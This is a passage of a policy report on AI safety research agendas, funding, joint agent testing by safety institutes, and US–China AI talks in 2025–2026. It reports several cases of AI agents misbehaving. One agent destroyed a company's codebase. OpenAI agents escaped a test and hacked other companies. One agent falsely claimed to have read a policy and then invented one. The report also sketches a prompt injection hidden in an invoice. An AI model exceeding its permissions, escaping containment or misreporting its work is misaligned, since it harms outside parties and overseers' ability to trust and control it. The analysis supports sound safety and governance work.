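| | Traceable identity | People can tell which agent acted and on whose authority |
| | Auditability | Reliable records of what the agent did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Tests of the agent's limits, followed by a gradual release |
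| | Adversarial resilience | Protection from deliberate attacks, including through suppliers' software |
| | Multi-agent stability | Limits on failures that spread between agents |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent has not drifted from its permitted behaviour |
| | Interruptibility | A way to stop the agent that it cannot disable |
| | Legibility | Reasoning and decisions that people can follow |
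| | Human oversight | Human review of high-stakes or irreversible actions |

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security. The main report says an agent deleted a software company's "entire codebase" in July 2025, and uses this as an example of why agents need limits. The headline of the Fortune article it cites says the tool wiped out a database. In either case, the agent had far more power to do damage than its task required.

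A company might use an agent to pay suppliers. The agent needs to read invoices and propose payments, but it does not need to change a supplier's bank details. If the company followed the companion report's suggestions, it would give the agent only the tools for this task, restrict them further as the work proceeded, and make the payment system authorise each action separately. If a fraudster hid instructions in an invoice, the agent might obey them, but it could not redirect the money to a new account. Engineers can build most of this today, but an agent with very narrow permissions is less useful.

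Multi-agent stability is much less mature. Suppose the company's purchasing agent deals with its suppliers' agents. It misreads an order and asks for too many parts, and the suppliers' agents raise their prices because demand seems to have grown. The purchasing agent takes the higher prices as a sign of a shortage and orders even more. Every agent has stayed within its permissions, so least privilege does not solve the problem.

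The companion report recommends modelling how errors spread, build up and feed back, and then designing controls for the whole system. But no single company runs the whole system in this example, and perhaps nobody knows when a series of reasonable orders becomes dangerous. Bengio and colleagues write that developers do not currently train language-model agents to handle strategic dealings with competing agents. Methods that work in research on simpler agents have yet to reach the most advanced systems.

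The drafters call their findings exploratory. Their evidence is limited because a developer's documentation can show that the company recommends a practice, but not that its staff always follow it or that it prevents accidents.

### How the agenda stood up to the summer of 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into other companies. The drafters had revised the 2026 edition after the May conference, and it does not mention the incident.

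Much of the agenda fits the incident well. The companion report's first hazard is an agent that gains more access than its task requires, and the main report includes research on confining agents so that their mistakes do not spread. The new section on internal use also looks well judged, because the agents were in a test rather than a customer product, and outside authorities would have had little chance to spot the danger. The victims were other companies, which strengthens the case for shared reporting.

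The 2026 drafters paid less attention to the possibility that testing itself could cause harm. They worried mainly that a model might mislead its testers. Their section on secure testing covers protecting a company's secrets from auditors and keeping the auditors' tests from the company, but not protecting outsiders from the model. They also cut the 2025 passage in which Song and colleagues called secure containment of risky systems "a growing challenge". Containment is no longer part of the research agenda, though the companion report still lists isolated test environments among its examples.

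The guide for officials also puts cyber-attacks under misuse, which suggests a human attacker, but in the OpenAI case the agents broke out of a test that their own developer was running. The guide's entry on cyber misuse gives advice on understanding attackers and little on agents that attack without a criminal's instructions. The main report comes closer to addressing such agents in its section on loss of control, where Bengio and colleagues want researchers to keep watching whether models as capable as Mythos could power fully autonomous agents in cyberspace.

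The incident does not by itself refute the judgement that AI systems cannot yet cause a loss of control, since agents can escape from one environment while people still have ways to stop them. But it makes the sentence repeated from 2025 look less reassuring, because the agents harmed real companies, not just imaginary ones in an experiment.

Other news from the summer supports the agenda more weakly. In July, the Paris Peace Forum described criminals' attempts to use open-weight models for entire cyber-attacks, which fit two of the critical priorities. Bengio and colleagues had also asked for ways to measure how far companies automate AI research and to judge whether an "intelligence explosion" was plausible. The September paper on that subject contained a similar request, but its first author, Alan Chan, had contributed to the Consensus, so it is not independent confirmation.

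The OpenAI incident could call for better practice or for new research, depending on how the agents got out. If they used a weakness security staff already knew about, the company mainly needed to apply existing methods. If they found one nobody knew about, researchers need to work out how to contain a system that may be better at finding flaws than the people who designed its containment.

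## Whether funding, joint research and government policy followed

Scientists can recommend better practice and new research, but someone else usually has to pay for it or require it. Between April 2025 and November 2026, funders, safety institutes and governments all took steps that fit the scientists' advice. They might have taken many of them anyway, so it helps to grade each step by its link to a statement:

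- explicitly based on it, if the people responsible give it as a reason
- consistent with it, if they did something it recommends without citing it
- unrelated, if neither is true

The Singapore Consensus recommends so many kinds of research that almost any AI safety grant would match it, so a match is weak evidence of influence. The statements of the International Dialogues contain fewer and more specific requests, so a match with one of them is stronger evidence.

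The second Singapore conference is the clearest example of an action explicitly based on the Consensus, since its purpose was to update the text. In January, however, Teo (2026) said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* that her government was still "assessing the need" for the conference.

### Money for safety research

In July 2025, two months after the Consensus came out, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several foundations, and the Canadian and Australian safety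 institutes.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals. The first is to find ways to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them. The second is to find ways to design systems that do not attempt them. Both goals are consistent with the Singapore Consensus, but UK AISI may have influenced the Consensus rather than followed it, because a UK AISI research agenda was one of the thirteen sources used to draft it.

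The fund's best-known grant has a similar history. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, received money for his "Scientist AI", which the 2025 Consensus describes. One part of the system will propose hypotheses and another will check them, and the two will communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio helped write the Consensus and was already promoting the idea, so the grant does not show that the reviewers got the idea from the Consensus.

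UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 60 projects were funded from more than 800 applications across 42 countries. Fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded, which suggests that the field had more ideas than it could fund, even if many of the applications were weak. The institute promised another round that summer. It later said on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

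Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation that also supports the Alignment Project, ran its own programme in 2026. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to more than $5 million, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out three aims:

- predict when AI systems will pursue goals that their developers did not intend
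- develop tests and safeguards that still work in unfamiliar conditions
- oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and groups of agents that interact

All three are consistent with the Consensus. Applications to the programme closed on 17 May 2026, the day before the second Singapore conference, so only the first edition of the Consensus could have influenced it. The programme also invites work on "model organisms" (deliberately flawed models), a topic the drafters cut from the Consensus that year.

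Singapore's government had the strongest reason to fund the priorities because it had organised the conference. Teo announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030 in the same speech in which she mentioned the Consensus, but she did not connect the two. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) lists responsible AI as one of four priorities for new research centres, alongside resource-efficient AI, new methods and general-purpose AI. The plan also covers training researchers and helping industry to use AI. The money could therefore support a responsible AI centre, which would be consistent with the Consensus, or unrelated work such as a project to plan factory maintenance.

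A month later He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked how the government would divide the money among fundamental research, applied research and talent. The ministry's reply (MDDI, 2026) began with general aims such as long-term investment and keeping the country's research competitive. Safety is only part of fundamental research, so even exact figures for the three areas would not show how much was for safety.

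A smaller Singaporean programme is closer to the subject. The *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025), from the national research programme AI Singapore, offers up to S$1.2 million a project, including up to S$300,000 for experts in the social sciences and humanities. One of its four themes is the control of AI agents, and the others are discrimination, copyright and social resilience. However, AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the first conference. The NUS AI Institute's *Seed Grant Call* also offers National University of Singapore researchers up to S$250,000 to prepare larger proposals, and its eligible subjects include "Responsible and Safe AI".

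There is no clear sign that any of these funders was responding to the Singapore Consensus. The new money was still significant for a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

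The Alignment Project's £27 million was tiny by the standard of the first International Dialogue, whose signatories wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. It would be a third of an £81 million budget, and a single leading AI company spends far more than that on research. Grants exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams, so they can't be used to measure how close anyone came to the target. But the Venice signatories had specifically wanted money for independent researchers, and grants are the right measure of that.

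### What the safety institutes tested together

The institutes' network kept running joint tests after 2024, and its third exercise moved from chatbots to AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes work on fraud, cyber-attacks and leaks of sensitive information. It lists participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United States is not listed, although it belonged to the network and American experts had helped lead the 2024 trial.

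During that exercise, the testers noticed that agents had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Korean and Singaporean institutes investigated, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Each institute designed six office tasks, such as handling a refund, booking a flight or welcoming a new employee. Three AI models, unnamed in the report, acted as the agents. Both institutes built their own simulated workplaces and ran all twelve tasks ten times with each model, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the human user and marked the results against yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria measured whether the agent had done the job correctly, and others whether it had handled the data safely. The marker gave an agent no credit for keeping secrets out of an email it never sent.

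In one task, the agent arranges a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting include a reminder, meant only for colleagues, to decide whether to sue the other company. The agent should send the reminder to colleagues and leave it out of everything the other company receives. If it attaches the full notes to the invitation, it arranges the meeting but reveals the possible lawsuit.

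The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B (closed) | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C (open-weight) | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

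The agents did much better on individual criteria, meeting at least 74% of those for correctness and 80% of those for safety in every group of runs. But one leak is enough to fail a run, even if the agent otherwise does its job perfectly. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which are confidential. When Singapore ran this task, models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run, but none of those runs was fully safe.

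The two institutes agreed closely on most results, with one large exception. Model B perfectly completed 58.3% of runs of Singapore's tasks when tested in Singapore, but only 35.0% when tested in Korea. Almost all of the difference was in correctness, since the model was fully safe in nearly every run in both places. The network's 2024 trial had the same problem, and it recurred here even though the institutes used the same tasks, models and marker.

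The marking also adds some uncertainty. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that in a first round with different models, people checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the AI marker on 18% of the safety scores. In the same round, an agent that could not open the company's policy on sharing data claimed to have read it, then made up a policy and followed it.

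These tests are consistent with the Singapore Consensus, but the institutes trace them to the network's earlier exercise. The tests also support the principle of least privilege in the 2026 companion report, because an agent cannot reveal supplier records it cannot open. They are weak evidence that rivals can work together, since South Korea and Singapore are on friendly terms and leaks of office data are a fairly safe subject to share.

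### Work between Chinese and Western researchers

Joint work with Chinese testers has had to take place outside the network. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore's regional tests of AI models for local languages and values also involved China, India, Japan and South Korea.

A new fellowship in Singapore is closer to the joint research described in the Consensus. It was due to run from 21 September to 4 December 2026, with housing, a monthly stipend of S$5,000 and up to $30,000 of computing power for each project. Fellows work on technical safety or governance, and SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* lists mentors from Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China, Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the American non-profit FAR.AI. The fellowship is consistent with the Consensus and could build lasting contacts, but a three-month programme for junior researchers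 is a much smaller step than two national laboratories testing each other's models.

In August 2026 Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua, was still asking for Chinese and American scientists, with colleagues from Europe and Singapore, to decide together which abilities to test and what evidence a developer should provide before release. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that cooperation should come before trust is rebuilt, since Cold War arms control relied on inspections and satellite images while the two sides distrusted each other. Cryptography could let a developer prove to outsiders which model it had run and what the model had done, without revealing the model's parameters.

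Dong also explains why Beijing may resist safety rules that Chinese scientists have endorsed. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy because they help protect certain companies and justify export controls. Chinese and Western scientists had jointly asked for safety cases in Venice two years earlier, but a government could still see the term as a way to shut out its companies.

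### New Delhi and the United Nations

The United States and China both signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The day before its release, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The quotation is from an AFP report published by Aletihad, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

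His government could do both because the declaration required little of it. The text recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", which is close to what the Americans had wanted in Paris a year earlier. On security, its main statement is that a deeper understanding "remains important". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations among the first signatories. The Indian government had delayed the release by a day to collect more.

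The total later rose to 91, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). Of the declaration's seven themes, only the one on trustworthy AI deals directly with safety. It includes the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing technical resources and good practice. The platform is consistent with the Singapore Consensus, which also encourages sharing. The rest of the declaration is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and economic growth, and is unrelated to what the International Dialogues had asked for.

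The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and had confirmed its 40 members by the time of the summit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would work towards "science-led governance". It is modelled on the UN's climate panel, which reviews evidence for governments, so it could do for all UN members roughly what the International AI Safety Report does for the countries that back it. This is consistent with the scientists' wish for a shared understanding of the risks, but the dialogues had also asked for institutions that could check whether countries and companies kept to agreed limits.

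### China's warning about loss of control

Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 was closer to the language of the dialogues. He said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech from the state news agency Xinhua. MIRI, an American group that wants governments to stop dangerous AI development, chose quotations that show China as a willing partner.

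The same collection makes it harder to credit the scientists' statements with the change. In July 2023, three months before the first International Dialogue, China's ambassador to the UN warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said he wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Chinese officials were therefore worried about control before the dialogues began. They may still have learned from individual scientists such as Zeng Yi, who warned the Council that month that AI might cause human extinction.

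The conference's closing statement repeats much of what Xi had said and adds some detail. According to the text reproduced by Jiemian, it calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and ways to trace what they have done. These requests closely resemble the principles on agents in the 2026 companion report, published the same month, but the statement does not cite that report. It also supports the UN panel and calls on leading AI companies to develop the technology "with prudence", without saying what should happen to a company that does not.

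Governments also signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in the city. Its main purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. It is open to every country and could one day take on safety work, but the statement does not give it the power to inspect models or enforce red lines. For now, it is mostly unrelated to the dialogues' demands.

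### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced regular talks with China on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the talks were named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Beijing also appeared to welcome the talks, based on The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). They were partly a return to an approach the two governments had tried in Geneva in 2024.

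The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal, as InfoCom noted. In a November speech covered by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel. They also expected to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

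The table compares these plans with four requests in the London statement, which the scientists had signed in April.

| London request | What the two governments had announced by 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading AI countries share signs of AI-enabled attacks | A direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents |
| Governments build the capacity to test models for cyber-attack abilities | An exchange of good practice on testing before release |
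| A legal agreement sets thresholds and delays for risky releases | Nothing comparable in the reported terms |
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA have to screen orders | Nothing comparable in the reported terms |

The plans are consistent with the two requests that would burden companies least, which are to warn about accidents and to discuss testing methods. Neither slows anyone down, whereas a delay required by law would give a rival time to catch up.

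Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two countries could warn each other, each government would need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one side tells the other. He thought a likely trigger for a warning was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected warnings to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital.

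These thresholds could produce very different channels. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and copied some files from a Chinese university but did no other damage, Triolo's trigger would lead to a warning, while Chan's probably would not. The university would want to know, but the company might fear that a full explanation would reveal how its agents work. Researchers who hope to learn from small failures before a large one happens would prefer Triolo's lower threshold.

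### Did scientists or incidents change governments' minds?

"Withdrawal" describes American policy less well in late 2026 than it did in early 2025, because the United States has since signed a summit declaration and opened talks with China on AI risks. It still rejects shared rules, and it does not appear among the participants in the network's test of agents. Britain refused to sign in Paris but then set up an international fund for alignment research, so "withdrawal" never described its policy on safety science well. China has become more active, although much of its effort goes into helping other countries use AI.

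The year's incidents explain the American change better than the scientists' statements do, because officials could see the need for a hotline from the incidents alone. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including out-of-control AI agents and cyber-attacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). After OpenAI's July disclosure about its escaped agents, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

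The incidents cannot fully explain why officials raised these risks, though. Xi warned about loss of control several days before OpenAI's disclosure. The London statement also focused mainly on non-state cyber-attacks, the other risk Bessent named. Officials could have taken these concerns from the scientists, from their own security agencies, or from news about Claude Mythos Preview and similar models. Bessent did not credit any of the scientists' texts in his reported remarks.

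Better relations between the two governments probably mattered as well. The AI agreement was part of a package that also included lower tariffs on some goods and talks on investment and rare earths. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed. If so, the scientists' more demanding requests would have failed that autumn however well they argued for them.

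The statements may have influenced the agreement's content more than its timing. Chinese and Western scientists had spent three years discussing incident reports, warning thresholds and pre-release tests, so officials who suddenly wanted a modest plan had several to choose from. But Chan and other policy experts had proposed similar exchanges, and the public record does not show whose version the negotiators used.
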